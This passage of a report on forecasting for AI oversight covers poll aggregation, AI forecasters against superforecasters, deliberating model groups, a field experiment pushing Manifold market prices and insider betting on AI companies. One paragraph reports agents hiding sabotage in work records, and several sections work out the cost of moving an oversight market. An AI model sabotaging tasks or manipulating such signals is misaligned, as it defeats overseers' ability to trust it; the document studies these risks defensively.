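On each question, it first threw out older forecasts, keeping only the most recent 20% from ordinary teams and the most recent 73% from superforecasters.

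It then took a weighted average, giving more weight to people who had been accurate before, updated often, spent more time on the platform or did well on the entry tests. Past accuracy mattered most. In the ordinary teams, the most accurate forecaster had about 16 times the weight of the median one. If that person says 80% and four median forecasters each say 40%, the simple average is 48% but the weighted average is 72%. This is close to the centralised network in Becker and colleagues' experiment, except that the project had months of scores to pick the central person from.

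The last step, extremizing, pushes the average away from 50%:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\bar{p}^{\,a}}{\bar{p}^{\,a} + (1-\bar{p})^{a}}$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the weighted average and $a$ is the strength of the push. With an average of 0.70 and $a = 1.5$, the top of the fraction is 0.586, the bottom is 0.586 + 0.164 = 0.750, and the result is 0.78.

The urn game shows why it can be right to make a group's forecast more confident than its members' forecasts. Two people each draw one ball in private, and both balls are red. Each correctly says that the chance of urn A is 2/3, so their average is 2/3. But anyone who had seen both balls would say 4/5, which is what extremizing the average with $a = 2$ gives. If both people had seen the same ball, 2/3 would be the right answer and $a$ should be 1. The right value of $a$ therefore depends on how much of the members' evidence is separate, which an organiser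 can rarely observe directly.

The project estimated $a$ from questions that had already resolved, and got 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters. A panel on catastrophic AI risk has no resolved questions from which to estimate $a$, and the choice of $a$ makes a big difference to small probabilities. An organiser who borrowed the tournament's value of 1.5 would reduce a panel average of 5% to 1.2%, using a value fitted to questions about elections and exchange rates.

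### Choosing people or choosing a mechanism

At the end of each season the project promoted the top 2% of each leaderboard. Poll forecasters qualified by Brier score and traders by earnings. They kept their status in later seasons unless they dropped out or asked to leave. By season 4 there were enough superforecasters to fill both a market and a poll, so the project could compare two mechanisms and two kinds of crowd on the same 136 questions:

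| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| LMSR market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team poll | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

These are Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale, with credit for near misses on questions whose answers have a natural order. That credit makes them lower than the 0.25 and 0.18 given earlier for the same polls.

Using superforecasters improved the score by 0.045, or about 21%, a highly significant effect. Using a poll instead of a market improved it by 0.015, with a standard error of 0.010 (p = 0.13). Atanasov and colleagues call polls and markets a statistical tie, but the data are also consistent with an advantage for polls of up to about 0.035, so they don't establish that the two perform equally well.

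Much of the remaining gap between the superforecasters' market and their poll seems to come from extremizing, the last step in calculating the poll's forecast. When the researchers applied the same extremizing to the market price, with $a = 1.32$, its score improved from 0.173 to 0.161. The traders had most of the information that the poll had, but the market price was not extreme enough.

Elaborate aggregation didn't make up for weaker forecasters either. A plain average of the superforecasters' latest answers scored 0.166, better than the 0.203 that the ordinary teams got with the full three-step method. When the researchers averaged only two of the ten superforecaster teams, chosen at random, these groups of about 26 people still scored 0.176. Each of the ten pairs they tried beat the fully weighted forecast of 430 ordinary people. This fits the arithmetic of shared error, under which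 adding people to a crowd soon stops improving its forecast. But the superforecasters also worked unusually hard, on average answering more than 70% of the questions and making over five forecasts on each.

The comparison is weaker because the project did not assign superforecasters to the market or the poll at random. Of the 107 who were already superforecasters in season 3, 85 chose the poll, and most newcomers stayed with the type of system in which they had qualified. The poll therefore got most of the veterans, who in season 3 had scored significantly better than newly promoted superforecasters. This should have favored the poll, so random assignment might well have narrowed the gap between the two mechanisms.

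Selection wasn't the only difference between superforecasters and everyone else. Superforecasters also had more practice, free workshops and, in the poll, equally keen teammates, while 62% of the ordinary forecasters had joined only that season. An organiser who wants the 21% advantage probably has to retain and support good forecasters as well as find them.

Identifying good forecasters requires scored questions. Among ordinary forecasters who stayed for two seasons, the correlation between their rank in one season and the next was 0.38 in polls but only 0.20 in markets, where a single large bet can decide a trader's result for the year. But once promoted to superforecaster polls, people from markets did as well as people from polls. That comparison included only 21 former traders.

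The superforecasters' best-known result is that they were more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information, a finding Atanasov and colleagues cite from a 2016 working paper. The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market run inside the intelligence services, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of who was forecasting from the effect of how their forecasts were combined. It still suggests that classified information helps less on such questions than one might expect.

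Polls have another practical advantage for oversight because only the organiser has to see the result. A market can't work without showing its price. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, has said that data concerns were key to stopping one of the company's internal markets, because anyone who looked at the prices on sensitive questions would have become an insider under securities law. An AI developer that asked its staff to bet on whether a model would fail a safety test would have the same problem.

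### AI forecasters against the best humans

The people who did best in the tournament now have competition from AI forecasters. An AI forecaster is usually a language model inside software that makes it search for news, split the question into parts and produce several forecasts to combine. By late 2026 the best of these systems were about level with the best human forecasters on near-term questions.

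The ForecastBench benchmark scores AI forecasters against superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the humans 0.017 Brier points ahead (on the 0-to-1 scale), equivalent to about a year of AI progress, and projected that models would catch up in November 2026. In July, ahead of that projection, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above them on the market questions, a result that is harder to explain by faster data lookup.

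The comparison is weakest on the human side because the superforecasters last took part in 2024. The two groups therefore answered different questions, and the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compared this to a race that the humans had left two years before. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute agrees that extrapolating from the superforecasters' earlier results becomes less reliable with time. The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

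Good Judgment also objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the benchmark leaves out teamwork, advanced aggregation and updated forecasts. The tournament gives some idea of how much advanced aggregation helps. In season 4, the full aggregation method improved the superforecasters' score from 0.166 to 0.156, or about 6%. This gain is modest, but it could matter when the contestants are this close.

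Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the stale baseline by having both sides answer the same new questions. Its human team consists of ten "Pros" with excellent records on the site, and its bot team of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, analysed the spring season, in which the Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots never saw them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, brought the series up to date in December:

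| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the bots' probability for the true outcome divided by the Pros' probability for it. A score of −20 means that where the Pros gave the true outcome 70%, the bots typically gave it about 57%. With a score of −0.26, the bots would have given it 69.8%. The summer difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935).

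The best individual humans were still slightly ahead of the bots. Four of the ten Pros finished above every bot, although in spring Pros had taken nine of the top ten places. Selection mattered for bots too, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best. An organiser who polls every available AI system makes the same mistake as one who prefers 430 ordinary forecasters to 26 good ones.

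The Metaculus Cup, an open contest for humans and bots with about fifty questions a season, gives a similar result. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that by 20 August a bot was leading the summer cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. He works with Preseen, but the leaderboard is public. One cup proves little because fifty questions leave a lot of room for luck, but three different comparisons with nearly level results are more convincing.

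### Beating the market price

An overseer who can already look up a market price learns nothing from a forecaster who copies it, even if copying gets the forecaster an excellent Brier score.

ForecastBench shows its participants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, compared 527 entries with the market price on the due date. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. The entries were at a slight disadvantage, because this price was ten days newer than the one participants had seen. But the benchmark's own models also did worse than the older price. On an index where always forecasting 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without seeing the older price and 68.1 after seeing it. Copying it would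 have scored 70.9.

Two entries came closest to beating the market: Cassi's system, by 0.022 Brier points, and the median superforecaster, by 0.017. Chance might produce two such results among so many entries. Dominus argues that these two should be judged separately because other people had singled them out beforehand, and each result is significant on its own (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). That seems fair, but the superforecaster result comes from 57 questions that 39 superforecasters answered on one day in July 2024.

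*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reports a similar result for general-purpose models. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds, the information they added to the price of a liquid market stayed near zero and did not increase with model size. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, but that comparison relies on the same 2024 round, so it isn't independent evidence in favor of the humans.

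Trading profits offer some evidence as well. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Stories like this come from people with something to sell, and traders who lose money rarely publicize it. They are still plausible, because a bot can check hundreds of small markets a week for mistakes that no human has time to find. The founder also said that he could not repeat the result, because his AI had already taken the easy profits and similar bots were now competing for the rest.

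If bots trade on this scale, a market price is no longer a purely human judgment. If an overseer consults a market, an AI forecaster that has read the market's price, and a human who has asked an AI, the overseer may think they have three independent opinions when they have little more than one.

### Models that deliberate

Researchers have also had AI forecasters exchange views, as human panels do. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, gave 202 Metaculus questions to groups of three models. Each model made a forecast, read the other two forecasts with their reasoning, and forecast again. In groups of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with the same background information, the exchange cut the error of the median forecast by about 4%, measured by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. Groups of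 three copies of one model did not improve and may have become slightly worse.

The evidence for the 4% gain is weak. Schneider and Schramm tested four set-ups without correcting for multiple comparisons, and a p-value of 0.017 would not remain significant under a strict correction. When they gave each of the three different models separate facts, the gain was about the same size but not significant. The facts didn't improve the models' forecasts, so the study can't show whether models are good at pooling information.

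A second team, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), found the same contrast between mixed groups and copies. Their paper, *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, adapted the human chatroom experiment to three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Discussion improved mixed groups' estimates of the number of disks in a jar and their judgments of research papers, but groups of copies did not improve on either task. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so discussion gives them little new information.

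They also asked mixed groups to forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup. The average of four groups' agreed forecasts was about as accurate as prices on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, even though the models had no access to news and their training had ended before the draw for the tournament. Coming close to the market was fairly easy, because its favourite won 35 of the 44 events, and anybody with a rough idea of which teams are strong will score close to the market on such questions. Google's model did better alone than the groups did, but it had been the weakest judge of the research papers, so nobody could have known in advance to rely on it.

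In one task, a test of AI oversight, the models read 50 records of an AI agent at work and rated how suspicious each one looked. Half of the records contained hidden sabotage. Discussion made the combined rating more accurate in 19 of the 25 sabotage cases and raised no false alarms. The agents in these records were a generation old, and their harmless behaviour was easy to recognise, so the result may not carry over to newer agents that are better at hiding sabotage.

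### What human forecasters still add

The best human forecasters can still improve an AI's forecasts after it matches their accuracy. If a human and an AI are unbiased and equally accurate, and their errors have correlation $r$, then by the formula for shared error, the average of their forecasts has an expected squared error $(1+r)/2$ times that of either one. The average's error is 25% lower at $r = 0.5$, but only 2.5% lower at $r = 0.95$. The correlation is probably high, because both will miss the same surprises. None of these comparisons measured it, or tested whether averaging in the best human forecasts improves the best AI ones, which is what an overseer would most want to know.

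AI systems are already cheaper than human forecasters for routine questions. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes, whereas a superforecaster team would take weeks and charge thousands of dollars. An oversight body could afford to ask AI systems hundreds of near-term questions about every new model and save its human forecasters for the questions on which those systems disagree. People who have seen a developer's confidential evidence still have an advantage, at least until someone gives the AI systems the same documents.

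Much less is known about questions unlike those in the benchmarks. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how this success declines on other kinds. His main example is the conditional forecast, which estimates how one event would change the chance of another. Many oversight questions take this form, such as how much delaying a release would reduce the chance of an accident.

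Long-run questions are even harder to test. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters for the probability that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Their forecasts were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10%. Nobody can score these forecasts until 2040, and their agreement is reassuring only if the three forecasters had different reasons for their answers.

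## A field experiment in moving prediction market prices

The forecasters in the intelligence tournament had little to gain from a wrong price. A market on whether an AI model will pass a safety test would attract people with more to gain from one, such as the model's developer, its investors and its competitors. Economists have long argued about whether such people could keep a price wrong for more than a few hours. In the first large field experiment on the question, the effects of small random bets on prices were still visible two months later.

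### The case that manipulators help

Robin Hanson, who designed the LMSR, argues that a market known to attract manipulators will be more accurate on average than one that doesn't attract them. In Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators*, he replies to the worry that coal and oil companies would distort a market on climate change. Hanson accepts that a purchase raises the price as long as nobody else reacts. But he reasons that anyone who pays more for a contract than it is worth hands money to whoever takes the other side, so if traders expect manipulators, more of them will research the question and bet on what they find.

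*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a mathematical model in which other traders are unsure what price the manipulator wants. These traders adjust for the manipulation they expect, so it has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part gives informed traders more chances to profit, which can improve accuracy on average.

Early laboratory tests supported the argument. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) set up markets in an asset that would pay one of three amounts. They told each half of the traders a different amount that it would not pay, so the traders' combined information revealed the answer. In some markets they also paid certain traders a bonus for a higher median price. According to Deck, Lin and Porter's *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2011), the other traders allowed for the bias and the manipulation failed. But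 those traders knew which way the manipulators would push the price. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008) added observers who had to forecast the asset's value from the market alone, and rewarded manipulators for swaying them. The manipulators tried, but the researchers found no evidence that the observers' forecasts got worse.

In these experiments the manipulators paid for their bad trades, which may have held them back. Deck and colleagues removed that restraint. Their manipulators knew the true value, had plenty of cash and earned money only when observers invested in the wrong outcome. These manipulators destroyed the market's ability to pool information and misled the observers, although the outstanding bids and asks stayed informative. Deck and colleagues deliberately favored the manipulators and ran only one session of each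 kind, so the experiment shows that manipulation can work but gives little evidence of how often it would. Still, a developer that stands to lose far more from a delayed release than from any bet looks more like these manipulators than the earlier ones.

### Attacks on election markets

Most earlier attempts to manipulate real markets had moved prices only briefly. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) examined a century of such attempts. On 15 October 2004, a single trader on the site TradeSports drove the price of George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Three minutes after the attack ended, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. The effects of a smaller attack that September lasted about 45 minutes. In New York's election betting markets between 1880 and 1944, party operatives bet openly, and newspapers sometimes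 accused them of rigging the odds. Prices generally returned to near their earlier level within days of the alleged manipulation.

Nobody can know where those prices would have gone without the attacks. One of the researchers therefore made 11 planned trades in the Iowa Electronic Markets in 2000, using a digit of the Dow Jones index to choose which party to back. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of the market's total volume. Half of the average price effect disappeared within two hours, and all of it within twelve. But when he traded in both of Iowa's linked presidential markets at once, as someone with inside information might, the effect lasted about a day. With only 11 trades, a small lasting effect would have been hard to detect.

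An attack can also benefit the trader before the price recovers. The October 2004 trader invested about $20,000 and got national press coverage, when a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* cost $200,000. Rhode and Strumpf calculate that buying the contracts back immediately would have lost the trader a little over 10% of the stake, or roughly $2,000.

### Random bets on 817 markets

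Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, used 817 markets, enough to look for smaller and slower effects. They ran the experiment on Manifold, where users create most of the markets. Users traded in mana, a currency they could buy at 100 units per dollar and donate to charity at the same rate, but not cash out. Manifold's prices were nevertheless well calibrated. Artificial intelligence was the most common topic in the experiment, with 103 markets.

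Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. In the first group they bought "yes" shares until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in the second they bought "no" shares until it fell by 5 points, and in the third they did nothing. Every market had at least 10 traders, and the average was 27. The researchers recorded prices hourly for 30 days and once more after 60 days. Random assignment spreads other causes of price changes evenly across the groups, so a gap well beyond what chance would produce must come from the bets.

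| Time after the bet | Gap between "yes" and "no" groups (points) | Share of the gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

After 60 days, a 5-point push left the price an average of about 2.8 points from where it would otherwise have been. By then 46 of the markets had resolved, and an old bet can't affect a price that has gone to 0 or 100%. In the other 771, the gap was 5.9 points. Prices reverted fastest in the first week, but the later pace is uncertain because unrelated news adds noise. The 95% confidence interval for the 60-day gap runs from about 3 to 8 points.

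Pushes of this size would do little harm to a market's average accuracy. Moving a well-calibrated price by 5 percentage points raises its expected Brier score by 0.05², or 0.0025 on the 0-to-1 scale. But a push could matter much more to a single decision. If a regulator delays any release with a market-estimated risk above 10%, pushing the price from 12% to 7% would let the release go ahead.

Traders in the main experiment may have had too little reason to correct prices in a currency they couldn't spend. Manifold later opened markets in Sweepcash, which users could redeem for dollars at roughly one to one, and Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 of them. They moved each price up or down by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap between the groups fell from 8 points to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six, a drop of about 42%. That is faster than in the main experiment,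 but the sample is too small to be sure, and busier markets may explain the difference. The manipulation still worked with redeemable money, at least in these markets, which had only 14 traders on average when the researchers bet.

### The cost of a push

Manifold's automated market maker uses the constant product rule for markets that open at 50%. Like the LMSR, it raises the price with every share it sells, but it works from a pool of shares. If the pool holds $y$ "yes" shares and $n$ "no" shares, the price of "yes" is

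$$p = \frac{n}{n+y}$$

Suppose the pool starts with 1,000 of each, so the price is 50%. An attacker pays in 105.5 units of currency:

1. The market maker turns the payment into 105.5 "yes" shares and 105.5 "no" shares. (One of each is always worth exactly one unit, because one of the two will pay out.) The pool now holds 1,105.5 of each.
2. It then hands over "yes" shares until the product of the two quantities is back at its starting value of 1,000 × 1,000. That leaves 904.5 "yes" shares in the pool, so the attacker receives 201.
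3. The new price is 1,105.5/(1,105.5 + 904.5), or 55%.

Since the payment equals the increase in $n$, and the product $yn$ stays fixed, raising the price from $p_0$ to $p_1$ costs

$$x = \sqrt{yn}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}} - \sqrt{\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}}\right)$$

The attacker hasn't lost this money, because the shares may pay out. If the true chance is 50%, the 201 shares are worth 100.5 on average, and the expected loss is only about 5 units. For larger pushes from 50% in the same pool, the figures are:

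| New price | Payment | Shares received | Expected loss if the true chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 106 | 201 | 5 |
| 60% | 225 | 408 | 21 |
| 75% | 732 | 1,155 | 155 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 2,667 | 667 |

Doubling a small push roughly quadruples the expected loss, so small distortions are very cheap.

The rule also makes it harder to hide a risk than to exaggerate one. In a pool with the same product, raising a price from 2% to 7% takes about 131 units, while lowering it from 7% to 2% takes about 3,355, because "no" shares are expensive when an event is unlikely. A developer trying to make an accident look less likely would have to tie up much more money than a competitor trying to make it look more likely. The expected losses are closer, at about 113 units for lowering the price and 62 for raising it, if the starting price was right in each case.

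### Why a false price persists

Hanson is right that manipulators subsidise informed traders, but the subsidy for correcting a small push in a small market may be too small for anyone to bother. If another trader pushes the price back from 55% to 50%, the pool returns to its starting position, so that trader gains what the attacker loses. Here the gain averages 5 units, which in mana were worth five cents, and earning it ties up about 95 units until the question resolves.

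Other traders may also believe the false price, because they usually can't tell whether a buyer is a manipulator or knows something they don't. In 2024, for example, a French trader bet about $45 million on Polymarket that Donald Trump would win the presidential election. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case of one wealthy trader distorting a price. But Trump won, and anyone who had bet against the trader to correct the price would have lost money.

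Rasooly and Rozzi model this by letting traders move part of the way from their own belief $\pi$ towards the price $p$:

$$\pi' = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)\pi$$

Here $\lambda$ is how much traders learn from the price. Take a trader who privately thinks an event is 40% likely. If the trader learns nothing from the price, pushing it from 50% to 55% widens the gap between price and belief from 10 points to 15. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, the trader's belief rises from 44% to 46%, and the gap widens only from 6 points to 9. The trader then has less reason to bet against the push, because their belief has moved toward the new price.

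In simulations with 11 traders whose beliefs ranged evenly from 0 to 100%, prices eventually reversed 40% of a 5-point push when no trader learned from the price. The reversal was incomplete because the traders had limited money and disliked risk. When traders learned more from the price, the reversal shrank to 33% at $\lambda = 0.4$ and 16% at $\lambda = 0.8$. At $\lambda = 1$, everyone believed whatever the price was, so prices reversed none of the push. With 61 traders and no learning, prices reversed 82% of the push.

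The model implies that false prices should fade faster in busy markets and where traders have another estimate to consult. To test the second prediction, the researchers checked which questions also appeared on Metaculus. All the differences after a week were in the predicted direction:

| Feature of the market | Gap closed: more active, or on Metaculus | Gap closed: less active, or not on Metaculus | p-value of the difference |
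|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| Question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
| Number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
| Total trading volume | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the researchers didn't assign these features at random. For example, a question on Metaculus may be easier to research, which would also help traders correct its price. The pattern is still plausible because it follows from a model the researchers had worked out separately. More traders helped, but even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which averaged 56, only 37% of the gap closed in a week.

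### Bigger attacks and deeper markets

The experiment tested one small bet per market. A sudden jump from 50% to 90% might look so suspicious that traders would reverse it at once, as they did with the 44-point crash on TradeSports. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that medium-sized price changes have the most lasting effect, but they didn't vary the size. They also think their results understate the danger, because a real manipulator could keep betting, vary the amounts and post misleading comments.

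The researchers' choice of markets could bias the result in either direction. They left out markets that would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2, to move by 5 points, and those may be the hardest to manipulate. They also left out questions that would resolve after 2025, which they thought might be easier to manipulate. Many questions in AI oversight would also take a long time to resolve.

Nobody has run a comparable experiment in very large real-money markets. Rasooly and Rozzi expect a price change of a given size to last longer there, even though more traders could correct it, because it would cost more to reverse and other traders might take the large bet behind it as a sign of real knowledge. In simulations by Smart and colleagues, a wealthy biased trader moved the price in proportion to their share of all the money in the market, and the distortion lasted longer when others herded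 or learned slowly. If that's right, a market's size protects it only when the manipulator's budget is small by comparison.

Trading records give a rough idea of how much money it takes to move a price. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, estimated how much net buying or selling typically accompanies a 5-point move. The median was $21,773 overall and $8,144 for technology markets, either of which would be trivial for a leading AI developer. These figures cover only the 43% of contracts in which the researchers could detect an effect of trading on price, and they measure money staked, so an attacker's loss would usually be smaller.

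Ibrahim and Zaki also found that the press rarely quotes markets that are cheap to move, which limits the harm a manipulator can do through the news. An oversight body that committed to consulting a small market on AI safety would lose that protection, because a manipulator could reach it without press coverage.

### Designing a market that resists

An oversight market would need traders with enough money and enough incentive to correct false prices. A sponsor can help by enlarging the pool. With ten times as many shares, pushing the price 5 points from 50% costs about 1,055 units, and correcting it earns about 50. But honest traders would also need more money to move the price, as they would with a larger $b$ in the LMSR. The question also has to resolve fairly soon, or few people will tie up money to correct its price.

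Traders would also need an estimate that doesn't come from the market. An organiser could run a prediction poll on the same question, collect the answers before the forecasters see the market price, and publish the result beside that price. The Metaculus comparison gives some reason to think this would speed up corrections, and a large difference between the poll and the price would give the overseer a reason to investigate.

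Smart and colleagues favour considering limits on how much each trader can stake, which would stop one rich participant from dominating. The organiser would have to verify identities, or a manipulator could get around the limits by opening more accounts. Limits also restrict honest traders, but several of them can correct a price together.

The overseer should also avoid relying on the latest price. Averaging prices over several weeks would have almost erased the effect of the TradeSports attacks, but would have done little about the bets on Manifold. Polymarket made a similar change to how it settles some very short cryptocurrency contracts, and *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the change sharply reduced manipulation of the prices that determine those contracts' payouts.

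Finally, traders should have to declare their interests. In the 2006 experiment, people could allow for the manipulators partly because they knew which way the manipulators would push prices. Declarations might also reassure an overseer who suspects manipulation. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, found that people acting as managers made worse decisions when they merely suspected manipulation, because they ignored useful information in unmanipulated prices.

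## Bets on AI companies: insiders, settlement and prices that change decisions

An overseer might welcome insiders to a prediction market because, unlike manipulators, they push the price towards what they know. Real-money markets on AI companies have provided early evidence of how insiders behave, because people who know when a model will come out can bet on the date.

### What traders can bet on

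The two main platforms, Polymarket and Kalshi, list contracts on release dates, on company events such as stock-market flotations, and on the rental price of AI chips. Some of the most popular ask who will have the best AI model at the end of the month. Polymarket asks for the company and Kalshi for the exact model, and both look up the answer on Arena, a site where users vote between the responses of two unnamed models. These are some of the results and volumes collected in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026):

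| Month | Winner on Polymarket | Polymarket volume | Winner on Kalshi | Kalshi volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Google | $7.5m | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.29m |
| December 2025 | Google | $36.3m | Gemini 3 Pro | $0.47m |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $22.5m | Claude Opus 4.6 | $3.23m |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | $8.2m | No listed model | $1.69m |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | $4.2m | No listed model | $0.25m |
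| October 2026 | Google | $4.2m | No listed model | $0.10m |

Over the 15 months to October 2026, these contracts drew about $202 million in trading on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi, although the platforms count volume differently. That is a small share of the platforms' combined trading, which reached about $20 billion a month in 2026, according to The Information.

Longer contracts attract much less money. A contract on which company would first score 1,550 on Arena during 2026 had drawn only $66,000 when Accrue, which republishes Polymarket data, recorded it. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, which can run until the end of 2027, had drawn $319,365 by early November 2026. A "yes" share in its most popular answer, $1.50 to $1.75 trillion, cost 68.3 cents and a "no" share cost 37.3 cents, although only one of them can pay a dollar. A trader who put the chance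 between 62.7% and 68.3% therefore could not expect to profit from buying either.

Contracts on computing costs attract even less trading. Advisor Perspectives (2026), republishing a Bloomberg column, reported in August that Kalshi's most popular such contract that month had drawn just over $100,000. Two days before these contracts closed, Kalshi's estimate of the price of a benchmark Nvidia chip was typically off by 10%.

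Markets and experts can also disagree widely. Kalshi has a contract on which company will lead the coding section of LiveBench, a set of automatically refreshed tests, on 31 December 2026. *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reported in August that traders were bidding close to 60 cents for Anthropic, while a panel of eight experts gave it a median chance of 35%. We can't tell from one result which forecast was better.

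In the magazine Asterisk (2026), the founder of an AI forecasting company analyzed thousands of Kalshi and Polymarket contracts. He judged the AI contracts too low in quality to help anyone choose a supplier or a regulation. His company competes with prediction markets, but the contracts' wording supports him, since a regulator learns very little about safety from a bet on which chatbot will win a popularity vote.

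### Suspected insiders

In December 2025, a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to The Information.

Two months later, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed an employee. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, which relays a report in *Wired*, reports that an internal investigation found the employee had used confidential information in connection with markets such as Polymarket. The data company Unusual Whales had also flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as likely to reflect inside knowledge of OpenAI. In the most striking group, 13 wallets with no previous activity appeared within 40 hours of the announcement of the company's web browser and bet a total of $309,486 on its launch date.

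In the largest known case, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accused the Google engineer Michele Spagnuolo of risking about $2.75 million on Polymarket contracts that depended on the company's internal data, and of making about $1.2 million (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, May 2026). These are allegations, and Law360 reported in *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* that his lawyers were considering several defences against what it called a novel theory.

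Suspicious betting patterns are weaker evidence than an investigation, because anyone who searches thousands of wallets for well-timed bets will find some that were just lucky. In November 2026, for example, *The New York Times* raised questions about a trader's winning bets on Senate races. *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory* (Abrams, 2026) examined the trader's wider betting history and found that it suggested other explanations.

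*Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* (Hong, 2026) cites a study in which law professors Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir examined bets that won nearly 70% of the time and made $143 million in profit. The win rate alone is weak evidence of insider trading, since anyone who buys at 70 cents in a well-calibrated market wins about 70% of the time. The profit is stronger evidence, unless the researchers were more likely to select bets that had won.

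### From welcome to crackdown

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, at first described insiders as an attraction. According to Gizmodo, he said it was "cool" that the site gave people a financial incentive to reveal information. Kalshi bans insider trading. It told ABC News (*'Survival is at stake'*, 2026) that it had opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and more than that in the first three months of 2026. Kalshi checks traders' names against official lists of paid campaign staff, who may not bet on elections, but AI companies publish no such lists of their employees.

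In June 2026 Kalshi began requiring traders in some sensitive markets to disclose where they work and set up a channel for whistleblowers, as 商傳媒's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026) reported. Disclosure is a step towards the declarations of interest that an oversight market would need, but a dishonest trader can lie or use a friend's account.

The American regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), filed its own civil complaint against Spagnuolo. In September 2026 it warned platforms about "mention markets", which are bets on whether a given person will say certain words or attend an event. According to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*, the agency sees a heightened risk of manipulation, which platforms must address before they list such a contract. A bet on a release date has the same weakness, because a few people decide the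 date. The agency has also moved to confirm that it alone, and not the states, regulates these contracts. Its critics doubt that it will be strict. *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* (Shaw, 2026) calls the regulators industry-friendly and argues that they are misapplying the law.

### Whether insiders should trade

Robin Hanson thinks insiders should trade because, as he told *Fortune*, "the purpose of the market is to inform decisions". His argument is especially strong for AI oversight, where a ban on insiders shuts out everyone who has seen a model's unpublished test results.

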